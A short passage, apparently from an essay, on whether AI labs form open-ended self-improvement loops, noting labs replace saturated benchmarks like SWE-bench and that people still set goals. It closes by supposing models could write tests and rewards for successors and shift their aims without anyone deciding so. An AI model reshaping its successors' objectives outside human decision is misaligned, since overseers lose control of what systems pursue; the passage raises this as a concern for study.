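The objective is harder to classify. A laboratory often changes its evaluators, for instance by adopting harder tests once its models score nearly perfectly on the old ones, as happened with SWE-bench. In that respect the whole laboratory is closer to an open-ended loop than the Darwin Gödel Machine is. But according to Anthropic, people still choose the goals, so it is mostly people who revise the loop's standards. If models come to write the tests and rewards for their successors, they could change what those successors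 pursue without anyone deciding that they should.
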